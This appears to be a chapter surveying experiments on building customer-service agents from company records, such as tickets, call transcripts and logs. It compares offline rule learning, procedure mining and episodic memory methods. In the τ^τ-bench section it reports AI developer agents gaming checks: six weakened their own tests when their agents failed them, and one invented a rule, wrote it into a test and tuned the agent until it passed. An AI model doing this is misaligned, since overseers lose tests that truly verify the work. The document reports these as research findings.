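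Diao and colleagues trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on three tasks in turn: a simulated web shop, household chores in a text world, and answering questions by searching. After each stage, they measured the model's success in new runs.

| Training so far | Web shop, new method | Chores, new method | Web shop, imitation | Chores, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 52.3% | 16.4% | 51.6% | 15.3% |
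| Then chores | 57.0% | 96.1% | 22.7% | 92.2% |
| Then search | 50.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 7.8% |

After the last stage, the model trained by imitation had lost nearly all its skill at the first two tasks, the shop and the chores, while the model trained with the new method had kept most of it. Each measurement on those two tasks used 128 runs, so chance can't explain differences this large. The models did about equally well on search, at 36.6 percent for the new method and 37.2 percent for imitation.

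The advantage on single tasks is less certain. When the student trained on only one task, the new method reached 59.4 percent in the web shop, compared with 51.6 percent for imitation, and 96.6 percent on chores, compared with 90.6 percent. The 95 percent margin for a web-shop figure is about 8.5 points either way. The practical gain in speed is clearer, as each training step ran 4.7 to 12.4 times as fast as in a similar method that acts in the environment. The speedup was largest on the task with the longest runs.

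The weaker teacher sometimes produced the better student. A teacher trained by trial and error succeeded in 64.8 percent of web-shop runs, and its student in 53.4 percent. A teacher trained to imitate the recorded runs succeeded in only 59.7 percent, but its student reached 59.4 percent. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the recorded histories, which resembled the second teacher's behaviour more closely than the first's. When they used a trial-and-error teacher's own histories instead, the student reached 70.8 percent, but collecting those histories required acting in the shop.

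A strong general model may likewise judge replies poorly in the middle of conversations that a company's staff conducted in their own way. The student model still trains only in recorded situations, so the method does not solve the problem of compounding error.

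## Experiments that turn records into written procedures

A company can add lessons from recorded conversations to the agent's instructions or knowledge base. The main difficulty is deciding which proposed rules to keep, because the company can't rerun those conversations to test them.

### TeleTune: keeping the rules that predict people's actions

*TeleTune*, which Chen and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of North Carolina published in October 2026, keeps a rule if it helps a language model guess what people did next. The records show people using office software and websites, and they contain actions but no stated goals. The method has five steps:

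1. A language model reads each recorded episode to the end and writes its probable goal in one sentence, such as reporting an overheating laptop as a high-impact incident. The prompt forbids it to list the steps, which would give away the answers.
2. The model drafts a library of workflows, or whole procedures. Short rules for single decisions come later.
3. With the library in its prompt, the model goes through about half of the episodes and predicts each next action. After a wrong prediction the program restores the recorded action, so one mistake doesn't spoil the rest.
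4. The model reads the first error from each of up to six episodes and proposes at most three changes to the library.
5. The program scores the old and new libraries on the other half of the episodes and keeps the new one only if the average score rises.

The score of library $M$ on episode $e$ is the share of actions predicted correctly,

$$Q(e,M)=\frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{t\in S_e}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_t=a_t],$$

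where $\hat a_t$ is the prediction and $S_e$ leaves out actions that nobody could predict from the record, such as clicks on unlabelled buttons. This is next-turn scoring, so it can't measure compounding error.

In one episode, someone filtering a list left the "assigned to" condition empty and ran the filter, while the model had filled in a name. This led to an accepted rule that the agent should run the filter when a value is missing and not guess one. For a new task, the agent receives the library and eight recorded episodes, which a program picks so that together they cover the parts of the task.

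Chen and colleagues tested the agent live on two benchmarks. WorkArena contains office tasks in ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests and records. Online-Mind2Web contains tasks on public websites, and they used 122 of these tasks. The table gives success rates with GPT-5.4 as the model, averaged over three runs. Agent Workflow Memory is an earlier method that also drafts workflows from records but doesn't check them by prediction.

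| What the agent received | WorkArena, single operations | WorkArena, combined operations | WorkArena, average | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 45.6% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 63.9% |
| Eight random episodes | 65.1% | 54.2% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 75.7% | 51.9% | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory and random episodes | 80.3% | 60.4% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| TeleTune | 92.3% | 61.8% | 77.1% | 80.6% |

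The gain is large for single operations, but the lead of 1.4 points on combined operations is smaller than the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that there were too few records of combined operations, with about three episodes for each kind compared with 30 for each kind of single operation. The program accepted four changes to the library for combined operations and 14 for single ones. The benefit also depended on the model. With Qwen-3.6, TeleTune beat the best alternative by 11.9 and 5.1 points on the two levels, while with Mistral-3.5 it was 0.5 points ahead on one and 1.1 behind on the other.

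Customers often raise a second request before the first is finished. In an experiment that resembles this, Chen and colleagues cut the WorkArena episodes into pieces and mixed pieces from up to four tasks together. With the most mixing, TeleTune still averaged 68.5 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for random episodes and just under 50 percent for Agent Workflow Memory. These figures come from single runs.

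### What TeleTune's offline score can replace

Learning the library for single operations took about 174 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Chen and colleagues calculate that testing the same 32 candidate libraries in live episodes would have taken about 2.8 billion, or 16 times as many. Live testing would have taken about 75 times as many for combined operations and 5 times as many for the websites. But using the library takes more tokens than using the other methods. A single-operation task took 637,000 input tokens, compared with 343,000 to 386,000 for the others, mainly because the program sends the whole 56-rule library at every step.

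The evidence that the prediction score tracks live success comes from one run on WorkArena's single operations. The score stayed near 50 percent while the program edited workflows, jumped from 51.3 to 66.9 percent when it added the first six rules, and ended at 73.0 percent. Chen and colleagues tested four of the accepted libraries live, and their success rates rose in the same order as their prediction scores, from 74.1 to 83.1, 88.7 and 92.3 percent.

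The four results are in the right order, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The libraries came one after another in the same run, so anything that grew during the run, such as the number of accepted edits, would have tracked live success just as well. The test also included only libraries accepted on the basis of their score, so it can't show how often useful changes were rejected. Nor does the score forecast the success rate, since the final model predicted 73 percent of actions while the agent completed 92 percent of tasks. Part of the difference may arise because the WorkArena records contain no screens, so the model had to predict from the goal and earlier actions alone, while the live agent could see the page.

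The records were unusually clean, too. TeleTune assumes that every recorded episode succeeded, and on WorkArena the episodes came from a solver that already knew the solution. In service logs, some staff look up the wrong order and some customers give up, so a library could raise its prediction score by predicting those mistakes. The benchmark tasks also have no customer who can misunderstand, object or leave.

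Some learned rules copy oddities even from these clean records. In one WorkArena episode, the justification entered for a new network switch was a string of unrelated words. Mistral-3.5's learned library lists that string as correct and the model's sensible prediction as wrong. But with the same method, Qwen-3.6 learned that expense records are in the "Cost" menu, the kind of local knowledge a new agent lacks.

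### Procedures from support tickets

Unlike TeleTune's records, support tickets contain a customer's problem and the reply that staff sent. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,883 tickets from five areas of technical support at Alibaba Cloud, where the agent drafts replies and an engineer decides whether to send them.

To build a procedure, a language model reconstructs what the engineer asked, checked and did in each ticket, and notes practices to follow or avoid. It replaces names, phone numbers and order numbers with placeholders. The system also identifies the tools engineers used most and searches the documentation for background. It then fills in a template with common misunderstandings, a decision tree for sorting requests, and branching steps for four to eight types of case. The steps for each type include a point where the agent hands over to a person. Every step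 must trace back to how an engineer resolved a ticket.

To revise the procedure, the system replays a batch of old tickets, and a judging model compares the agent's draft with the engineer's reply. Where they differ, another model checks for missing knowledge, wrong tool use, too many or too few questions, and poor tone. The system then counts the faults that recur across the batch, traces them to a section of the procedure, and edits that section.

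Liu and colleagues sorted the tickets by date, used the first three quarters for three rounds of revision, and kept the last quarter for testing. Before any revision, agents using procedures built from tickets fully agreed with the engineers in 60.6 percent of replies, averaged over the five areas. The figure was 56.3 percent with procedures from a general-purpose tool that had information about the company's software tools but not its tickets. Three rounds of revision added 9 to 12 points to every starting version, including 11 points to procedures that experts had written by hand. A revised version scored 13.8 points higher than the system already in production, which combined decision trees with hand-tuned prompts.

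Liu and colleagues conclude that automatic revision can surpass expert-written procedures. Their measure favours that result, because the system revises procedures until the drafts resemble the engineers' replies, and the score measures that same resemblance. However, the judge also accepts a different reply if it fits how the ticket was finally resolved, and the judge agreed with human experts on more than 90 percent of a sample. Each draft continued a recorded history, so no customer could react to it.

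Mistakes in tool use and tone declined every round, but mistakes in knowledge stopped declining after the first. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this plateau to the tickets. Engineers had given contradictory replies to similar problems, and experts had often left out the reasoning behind an unusual fix. Another round of revision on the same tickets can't recover that reasoning or determine which engineer was right.

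*SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform. A model first removes some bad examples: tickets that staff never resolved, intermittent problems, and cases that ended in a temporary workaround for a known bug. It then drafts a procedure three times for each remaining ticket, and an expert steps in if the drafts disagree too much about the cause. Each stored procedure records either that a person wrote it or which ticket it came from, so an engineer can trace and correct it.

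On 100 difficult tickets, the assistant found the right cause in 73 percent of cases with these procedures and 63 percent without them. The stored procedures include some that experts wrote by hand, so the difference doesn't measure the value of those drawn from tickets alone. Comparing the three drafts can reveal that the model reads a ticket differently each time, but it can't catch an engineer's mistake that the ticket states clearly, because all three drafts will repeat it.

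### Procedures and answers from call transcripts

Laskar and colleagues went further by correcting what staff had done in some of the calls. For each cluster of similar calls at Dialpad, they sampled up to ten transcripts, had a model write instructions for each call, and merged these into one procedure. A judging model then repaired faults in the procedure, such as skipping an identity check or disclosing information the caller had no right to.

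They used the 80 procedures that experts approved to generate 1,800 test scenarios, and kept 500 that GPT-5.5 had handled successfully. Each of the 17 models received the relevant procedure, simulated tools and a simulated customer. Five language models judged the conversations, including GPT-5, which was also one of the 17. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 45.0 percent on average. The best open model with fewer than 20 billion weights, Qwen3.5-9B, passed 21.6 percent.

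These rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8 percent of conversations according to the strictest judge and 58.6 percent according to the most lenient, although all five ranked it first. A simple automatic check passed far more conversations than any judge did. It tested whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones and brought the conversation to an end. Ministral-8B, a small model, passed this check in 86.8 percent of conversations but satisfied the judges in only 10.8 percent. The experiment measures how well models follow procedures drawn from calls, but it can't show how much the procedures help because no model was tested without one.

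Some systems extract answers instead of procedures, and must decide what to keep out of the knowledge base. *AI Knowledge Assist* draws question-and-answer pairs from calls at 20 companies. An outside service first removes personal details from the transcripts. A model then extracts the pairs, with instructions to leave out personal information, answers that apply only until a certain date, and anything specific to one customer's account. After similar questions are grouped, a model applies the same exclusions while writing one or more representative answers for each group. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 91.8 percent on a combined measure of correct and missing pairs, as judged by GPT-4o.

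The date filter catches an answer such as "the offer ends on Friday" but misses "you can return unused items within a month", which sounds permanent but becomes wrong if the company shortens the period. *AI Knowledge Assist* proposes comparing answers from new calls with stored answers to the same question, and treating a large difference as a sign that the old answer has expired. This is a sensible use of the log, but a difference could equally mean that the newer agent made a mistake. If answers within a group conflict and the model can't merge them, its instructions allow it to keep both.

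*From Transcripts to AI Agents* filters calls by conversation quality. A model grades each reply on clarity, politeness and how well it fits what was said before, and only calls scoring above 0.8 move on to selection. The grading of clarity and politeness explicitly excludes factual correctness, so a courteous, confident and wrong answer can pass. The system then selects calls one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most new topics. This covers many topics with few calls, but all the agent's information on a topic may come from a single conversation.

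In simulated calls, the resulting agent handled 35 percent of estate-agency enquiries and 25 percent of recruitment enquiries without a transfer. Its reported factual accuracy was 97 percent for estate-agency enquiries and 94 percent for recruitment enquiries. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the knowledge extracted from the calls, so an answer that repeated an error by the original staff would count as correct.

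### Building a whole agent from a company's records

In *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the τ-bench family, an AI developer is given a company's records and must build its service agent. The developer has to work out the company's policy and then write the software. It can question a simulated client, and it must connect to the client's systems and keep each conversation within a cost budget. Simulated customers then test the finished agent on cases the developer has never seen.

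The records include handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets, emails, screenshots and recordings. Shi and colleagues made them by splitting each company policy into separate facts, such as a single fee or cancellation condition, and having language models write documents containing those facts. Some records contradict each other, and some cite missing documents. In some tasks, only the client knows part of the policy.

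Across the 53 building tasks, the best of the six configurations, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9 percent of simulations. Reference agents built by an expert passed 82.2 percent. The expert already knew the true policy, so this result shows that the tests can be passed, but not how well a person would do from the same records.

| Domain | Building tasks | Facts in the company policy | Best configuration overall |
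|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% |
| Retail | 6 | 119 | 72.8% |
| Telecoms | 6 | 155 | 48.2% |
| Banking | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% |

Banking supplies two thirds of the tasks, so it dominates the total. If each domain counted equally, the same configuration would score about 46 percent.

Shi and colleagues attribute the largest losses to policy that the developers never read. On banking tasks with the full set of records, each developer opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, ran between 22 and 53 keyword searches, and built its agent from the results. These agents passed one of 93 simulations, and one of them told a customer that it had no verified list of the bank's credit cards. Keyword search works well in program code, where names are exact, but the sentence in a transcript that changes a rule may share no words with the query.

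The developers also left gaps that the client could have filled. In tasks with 20 to 25 requirements that only the client knew, they asked at most four questions. One developer searched three times for a missing memo, decided that the gap was part of the task and delivered the agent, although a single question to the client would have produced the missing figure, 2,500 dollars. Agents averaged 0.16 when their developer asked no questions and 0.50 when the developer asked four or more. Developers who ask more may also be better in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

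Other failures came from building the software:

- **Faulty connections.** No developer noticed that search results continued on further pages. Some agents told customers that a booking had failed when it had gone through.
- **Cost.** Twenty-one agents exceeded the budget, and for ten of them the penalty wiped out the entire score. On average, though, developers spent only about half of what they were allowed and didn't try stronger models.
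- **Design.** Almost all built the same simple loop of one model and its tools. In a telecoms trial, a one-line hint to sort requests by purpose and review tool calls raised the score from 31 to 67 percent.
- **Testing.** Six developers weakened their own tests when the agent failed them. Another couldn't find a rule, so it invented one, wrote it into a test and adjusted the agent until it passed.

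Shi and colleagues don't separate the points lost in reading the records from those lost in building the software, but the main cause seems to differ by domain. In banking, better software would have helped little while the agents didn't know the policy. In the telecoms trial, the records stayed the same, so the 36-point gain came from design. The mining methods used at Alibaba Cloud and Dialpad process tickets or transcripts one by one, which should prevent the failure seen in banking, but none of the six configurations worked that way.

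The benchmark is also easier in one respect than working with a real company's records. Its makers ensured that every fact was available, either in the records or from the client, and checked the documents for consistency. At a real company, some facts may be unavailable and records may conflict, and often nobody has written down which of two conflicting practices is correct.

### Staff practice and company policy

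A record shows what staff did, which may differ from what company policy allows. Most of the scores in this section can't show that difference, because they measure agreement with the records.

| Work | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The action the person took |
| Liu and colleagues | The engineer's reply, or one that fits the ticket's resolution |
| *AI Knowledge Assist* | What the agent said in the call |
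| *From Transcripts to AI Agents* | Knowledge extracted from the calls |
| Laskar and colleagues | A procedure from the calls, after repairs and expert review |
| *τ^τ-bench* | The company policy, which the benchmark's makers know |

Suppose company policy limits a goodwill voucher to 10 euros. In 400 recorded complaints, staff gave 20 euros 300 times, because a supervisor had approved it in conversation, and 10 euros the other 100 times. A procedure drawn from these records will set the voucher at 20 euros. Correcting it to 10 euros would lower agreement with the records from 75 to 25 percent, so a program that keeps only the edits that raise agreement will reject the correction.

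Temporary workarounds end up in written procedures in a similar way. If staff send every customer to another department while the refund tool is broken, hundreds of consistent episodes will support a step that makes no sense once the tool works again. Pooling the episodes of a task removes one person's mistake but reinforces a habit that everyone shares. Screening out tickets that mention a known bug, as Shen and colleagues do, helps only if the ticket says the fix was temporary.

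Expired rules are easier to find when episodes are divided by date. If a program divides them at random, as in TeleTune, an expired rule can look accurate in both halves. Liu and colleagues divide them by date, so the old version of a rule that changed before the last quarter will not match the later replies. But they instruct their editing model never to delete content that works, so it may add the new rule and leave the old one beside it. Neither method can detect a rule change that happens after the last record.

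Some steps that the written policy doesn't mention are worth keeping, because much of what makes the records valuable is missing from the handbook, such as where to find expense records or which question quickly separates two similar faults. A company can compare each step with the current policy, delete the steps it forbids, and ask whoever is responsible for the policy about those it doesn't cover. Linking each procedure to dated tickets makes this review faster, because the reviewer can see whether a step dates from before the rules changed.

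Procedures still need expert review after automatic checks. At Dialpad, experts rejected 50 of the 130 procedures that a language model had already checked and repaired.

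## Experiments comparing single-episode lessons with lessons pooled over a task

A lesson drawn from one conversation may reflect luck. Pooling episodes of the same task reduces this risk but requires deciding which episodes belong together. Most experiments comparing the two approaches use benchmarks, where an agent can attempt an identical task several times.

### How much chance error pooling removes

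Suppose a customer has rejected the suggested order. Asking which order the customer means resolves 80 percent of such cases and showing a list of recent orders resolves 60 percent, but the company doesn't know these rates. If it compares one episode of each, the probability that asking works and the list fails, which gives the correct ranking, is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The probability of the wrong ranking is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. In the other 56 percent of comparisons, both episodes end the same way and give no ranking.

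| Episodes of each action | Correct ranking | Wrong ranking | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| 4 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 20 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| 50 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Wrong rankings are slightly more common with four episodes of each than with one, because ties are rarer. After that they decline, since the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates shrinks with the number of episodes $n$:

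$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

With 50 episodes of each action, the standard error of the difference in resolution rates is about 9 points, well below the true difference of 20. If the list resolved 75 percent of cases instead of 60, the company would rank the two actions wrongly 24 percent of the time with the same number of episodes.

Counting outcomes understates what one episode can teach, because the episode's text sometimes contains the rule. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent gave a translation tool the word "English", and the tool rejected it and requested a two-letter language code. One such episode is enough to learn the rule. When success depends on how a customer reacts, one episode is much weaker evidence. *Hippo* (2026) adds that a single failure may not show whether the plan was bad or the agent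 carried out a good plan badly.

Runs that start identically often end differently. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran tasks from τ²-bench and two other benchmarks 50 times with each of three models, after discarding tasks that a model always solved or always failed in ten trial runs. They then trained a program to predict whether a run would succeed based on how closely it resembled earlier successes and failures at the same task. With two labelled successes and two labelled failures, the program predicted as well as the best simpler methods did with eight of each.

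A few labelled attempts at a task therefore contain a lot of information, at least for a program that has already learned from other tasks. However, something can predict failure without causing it. For example, a customer's third complaint may predict failure very well, but an agent that learned to discourage complaints wouldn't fix the problems behind them.

### Errors that pooling leaves in place

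Pooling removes only the error that comes from having few episodes. In the refund example of confounding, where staff mostly gave immediate refunds in simple cases, a larger pool would make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion.

Inaccurate outcome labels have the same effect. Suppose the company counts every case as resolved unless the customer asks for a person. When asking for the right order fails, 10 percent of customers give up without asking for a person, and when the list fails, 75 percent do. The recorded success rates are then 82 percent for asking and 90 percent for the list, although asking solves more cases. Comparing one episode of each gives the wrong ranking 16 percent of the time, and comparing 50 of each gives it about 85 percent of the time. With 500 of each, the company almost always chooses the worse action.

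The SoPivot method in *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) addresses confounding by trying a fixed set of alternative actions at the same point in a conversation and continuing to the end several times after each one. Everything before the choice is identical, so differences in the average result come from the action. A company could do this only with simulated customers.

### Lessons from single conversations

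Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemOrb*, built a memory for customer-service agents in online shops. It works as follows:

1. After a conversation, a language model reads the full record and writes a reflection on what went wrong or right, ending with a new plan.
2. The program stores the reflection with the customer's words, a label for the customer's mood and the time.
3. When a new request arrives, the model rewrites it as a search query. The program finds the five most similar reflections, which may come from other customers, and adds them to the agent's prompt.

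In one failed conversation, a customer asked for installation help, cancelled an order and claimed cashback for a review. The reflection's plan was for the agent to check how the customer had paid and use the gift-card refund tool only for gift-card payments, which is a reusable lesson. The plan also contained the customer's 12-digit order number, which helps only if that order comes up again.

Huang and colleagues gave their agents ten rounds on the same 53 household-appliance tasks and 77 clothing tasks, keeping the memory between rounds. By default, the benchmark skips tasks that an agent has already solved and retries the rest, so the score rises even for an agent that learns nothing. After ten rounds, three models had solved 89, 68 and 66 percent of the appliance tasks without memory, and 94, 94 and 75 percent with it. After nine rounds on the clothing tasks, each model had solved two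 more tasks with memory than without it.

Chance alone produced large differences in this test. In the first round, before the memory held anything, the agent with MemOrb scored 13 points higher than the plain agent for one model and 13 points lower for another. Huang and colleagues report a gain of up to 63 points, but the two agents differ by at most 30 points in any round. The reflecting model also received the benchmark's own scores for tool use, search and answers, which no service log contains.

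*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) removed the need for such scores by having a language model judge whether each attempt succeeded. The model then extracts several short lessons from the attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. It draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The program stores every lesson and retrieves the most similar ones for each new task. Because tasks arrive one after another, the agent mainly uses its lessons on tasks it hasn't seen before.

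### Comparing several attempts at one task

ReasoningBank also has a parallel variant, which makes several attempts at each task and has the model compare them before writing lessons. This should remove advice that fits one lucky attempt but conflicts with the others. The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, with five attempts per task in the parallel variant.

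| Model | No memory | Lessons from single attempts | Lessons from comparing five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

Lessons drawn from single attempts account for most of the improvement, and comparing attempts at the same task adds another 2.4 to 3 points. Ouyang and colleagues argue that making more attempts but drawing lessons from each one separately misses what could be learned by comparing them.

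Comparing attempts can't remove an error they all share. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, even though company policy forbids it. After the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. They call it a *self-confirmation trap* when an agent makes an error, defends it when reflecting and keeps it as guidance.

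Their method, Execute–Distill–Verify (EDV), divides the work among three language models:

1. **Execute.** Two models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill.** A third model reads all four attempts, the company policy and the tool results. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the policy before accuracy and accuracy before speed, and proposes one to three lessons.
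3. **Verify.** The first two models review each lesson separately against the same evidence. The program stores a lesson only if both approve it.

The reviewers can catch a shared error if it contradicts the written policy, while comparing outcomes alone might miss it. But the reviewers don't test the lesson in a new attempt, and they are the same models that made the original mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues checked the reviewers' decisions against human labels. Of every 100 proposed lessons, 80 were correct and 20 wrong. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct lessons and 2 of the wrong ones, so removing most of the wrong lessons also meant losing about 14 correct ones. In a separate check on retail tasks where at least one attempt had failed, three human annotators looked for traps in the stored lessons. They found traps in 22 percent of lessons from simple self-reflection,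 16 percent from ReasoningBank, 11 percent from its parallel variant and 5 percent from EDV.

Bad lessons affect later conversations. Zhu and colleagues selected cases in which the agent retrieved a bad lesson and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of runs with the bad lesson, 55 percent without it and 65 percent with a corrected version.

### Revisited and held-out tasks

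Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on τ²-bench in two ways. In the first, the agent retried the tasks that had produced the lessons, in new conversations. The model MiniMax-M2.1 served the simulated customers in every case, and the memory stayed fixed. In self-reflection, an agent makes one attempt and stores its own lessons from it. The parallel variant made four attempts per task in these tests.

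| Revisited tasks | No memory | Self-reflection | ReasoningBank | Parallel variant | EDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 61.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| Retail | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Telecoms | 85.5% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 92.4% | 99.1% |
| Average | 76.4% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 86.6% |

These figures partly measure how well an agent remembers a particular task. For the second test, Zhu and colleagues randomly split each domain's tasks in half, built the memory from one half, tested on the other, and swapped the halves. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

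| Held-out tasks | No memory | Self-reflection | ReasoningBank | Parallel variant | EDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 61.5% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Retail | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Telecoms | 85.5% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| Average | 76.4% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Lessons from self-reflection raised the average by 1.3 points on the tasks they came from but by only 0.1 on held-out tasks. The two methods that compare attempts kept most of their gains on held-out tasks, even though each memory was built from half as many tasks. EDV beat the parallel variant on held-out tasks by 4.0 points in airline, 2.0 in retail and 5.8 in telecoms.

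Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so a lead of 4 points means two more tasks solved in each pass, which could easily be chance. The telecoms result is stronger, because the failure rate fell from 8.6 to 2.8 percent. But the telecoms tasks are combinations of a limited set of faults, so a held-out task probably shares some of them with tasks that supplied the lessons. A real service would benefit similarly only if its new requests also combined familiar problems.

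### More attempts or more review

On held-out tasks, EDV averaged 7.2 points more than ReasoningBank's single-episode lessons. The parallel variant accounts for 3.2 of those points. The other 4.0 come from EDV's other differences: different models, a separate model to write the lessons, and review. Zhu and colleagues tested these parts separately only on revisited retail tasks.

| How the lessons were made | Retail tasks solved |
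|---|---|
| Self-reflection on one attempt | 82.9% |
| Four attempts by one model | 84.9% |
| Four attempts by different models | 85.9% |
| EDV without review | 87.1% |
| EDV | 88.6% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 83.3% |
| Parallel variant, four attempts | 86.0% |
| Parallel variant with review | 86.4% |
| EDV with MiniMax-M2.1 in every role | 86.6% |

The total gain over self-reflection is 5.7 points: 2.0 from making four attempts, 1.0 from using different models, 1.2 from adding a separate writer and 1.5 from adding review. The total gain over ReasoningBank is 5.3 points, of which 2.7 come from comparing four attempts. More attempts therefore account for about a third to a half of the gain on these tasks. Review adds 0.4 to 1.5 points, depending on which method Zhu and colleagues added it to.

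The design can't narrow this down much further. One point in retail is roughly one task per pass, so several of these steps could be noise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully specify who wrote the lessons in the two rows with four attempts, so those rows don't isolate the effect of using different models. They also don't describe a version that makes four attempts and draws a lesson from each one separately, so the benefit of having more evidence can't be separated from the benefit of comparing it.

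The last row suggests that much of EDV's lead depends on using several models. With MiniMax-M2.1 in every role, EDV scored only 0.6 points above the parallel variant, which used the same model. A company with only one model might gain little from the extra roles. EDV used 13.5 percent more tokens than the parallel variant to build the memory, but 11 percent fewer when serving customers.

### Hints from a fixed set of records

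All these methods let agents attempt tasks while building the memory, so they aren't strictly offline. Zhu and colleagues call their construction stage offline because it ends before the test, but it requires new conversations with simulated customers. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed collection of recorded runs, which is closer to what a company with a service log has.

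The system can draw a hint from a single run, a comparison of two runs, or a larger set. A language model first picks out the decisive steps, such as a repeated wrong click. The system then shortens the record of the run, keeping every action and result but including page contents only around those steps. Another model call turns the shortened record into a hint, which the system stores with a description of the situation where it applies. The system can use runs that all failed, whereas the earlier method AutoGuide needs a success and a failure to compare.

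Nekoei and colleagues compared hints from one complete run with hints from two shortened runs, using GPT-5 both to write the hints and to act as the agent. On simple web pages, the success rate was 71.5 percent without hints, 71.8 percent with hints from one complete run and 73.9 percent with hints from two shortened runs. On office tasks in WorkArena, the corresponding rates were 66.1, 71.5 and 77.0 percent. Because the number of runs and the shortening changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. On one task, sorting a list of hardware, shortening alone raised the success rate from 10 to 70 percent.

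The WorkArena records also resemble a service log in that each task comes in many versions with different details, and the tested versions were not among those recorded. A company likewise gets many requests about damaged items, but never the same item and customer twice. When Nekoei and colleagues removed all hints drawn from the tested task, leaving only those from other tasks, agents still improved on WorkArena. On the more varied WebArena-Lite, the differences were within noise.

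### When one detailed episode helps more

A summary can leave out a detail that the next case needs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, measured this loss with 623 successful recorded runs and 2,391 new tasks derived from them. For each new task, a program selected one earlier run. The agent then received the whole run, a summary written in advance, or a note written for the new task. The note lists the procedure to keep, the values to look up again, the conditions under which the procedure applies, and the final check.

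Some new tasks were identical to the recorded one, while others differed in details such as the person, date or file. The table shows how many points each form of memory added to the success rate, compared with using no memory.

| Details changed | Whole run | Summary | Note for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +26.9 | +18.2 | +29.6 |
| One | +19.3 | +15.6 | +28.6 |
| Two or three, or one central constraint | +9.7 | +10.2 | +24.5 |
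| Four or more, or both the subject and the starting state | +2.2 | +5.3 | +20.1 |

Giving the agent the whole run works better than giving it the summary when little has changed, because the exact steps still work. When many details have changed, the agent copies old ones from the run. On the tasks in the table's last row, agents with the whole run used an outdated value 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for agents with the note. A customer-service agent that made this mistake could cancel another customer's order. Li and colleagues did not measure irreversible damage or breaches of company policy.

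Whole runs also helped less when they were longer. Those with five to ten actions added 18.4 points, while those with more than 35 added only 2.9. Summaries of these long runs added 4.6 points, and notes added 13.2. The longer runs came with harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole decline.

The summary in this experiment condenses a single run, so the results compare a detailed account with a brief one and don't directly compare lessons from one episode with lessons from many. They do show that an agent can lose useful information when a developer replaces episodes with general advice. For example, a pooled procedure for damaged items might omit how staff handled a delivery to a hotel, which the agent would need to know to help the next hotel guest.

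Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, also found whole episodes useful. Their agent, which retrieved whole episodes, completed 83.6 percent of simulated household tasks. Five published methods that manage or condense memory in other ways had scored between 33.6 and 42.7 percent with the same base model, though Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues warn that the set-ups differed between papers. Their stored episodes came from a scripted expert, and the test tasks closely resembled the recorded ones. Li and colleagues found whole episodes most helpful when the tasks were similar in this way.

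A company can use both pooled and single-episode lessons. It can pool episodes to learn which procedure works best, store the originals, and write a note from the closest one when a new request arrives. Li and colleagues' notes made this practical because they used about half as many tokens as giving the agent the whole run, even counting the tokens used to write them.

### Which episodes belong together

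Benchmark attempts are already grouped by task. Four attempts at one τ²-bench task share the same customer instructions, order and database, so they don't differ in how hard the case was. Pooling similar conversations from a service log confounds the agent's behavior with the difficulty of the case. For example, if four refund conversations come from four customers, one may have succeeded because the agent asked a better question or because that customer had a simpler problem.

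Exact repeats of a request are also rare. Huang and colleagues say that fewer than 5 percent of e-commerce queries recur, but they don't explain how they obtained the figure. They also note that thousands of new products appear every day. A company therefore has to group conversations by kind of request, and the breadth of each group determines what the company can learn from it.

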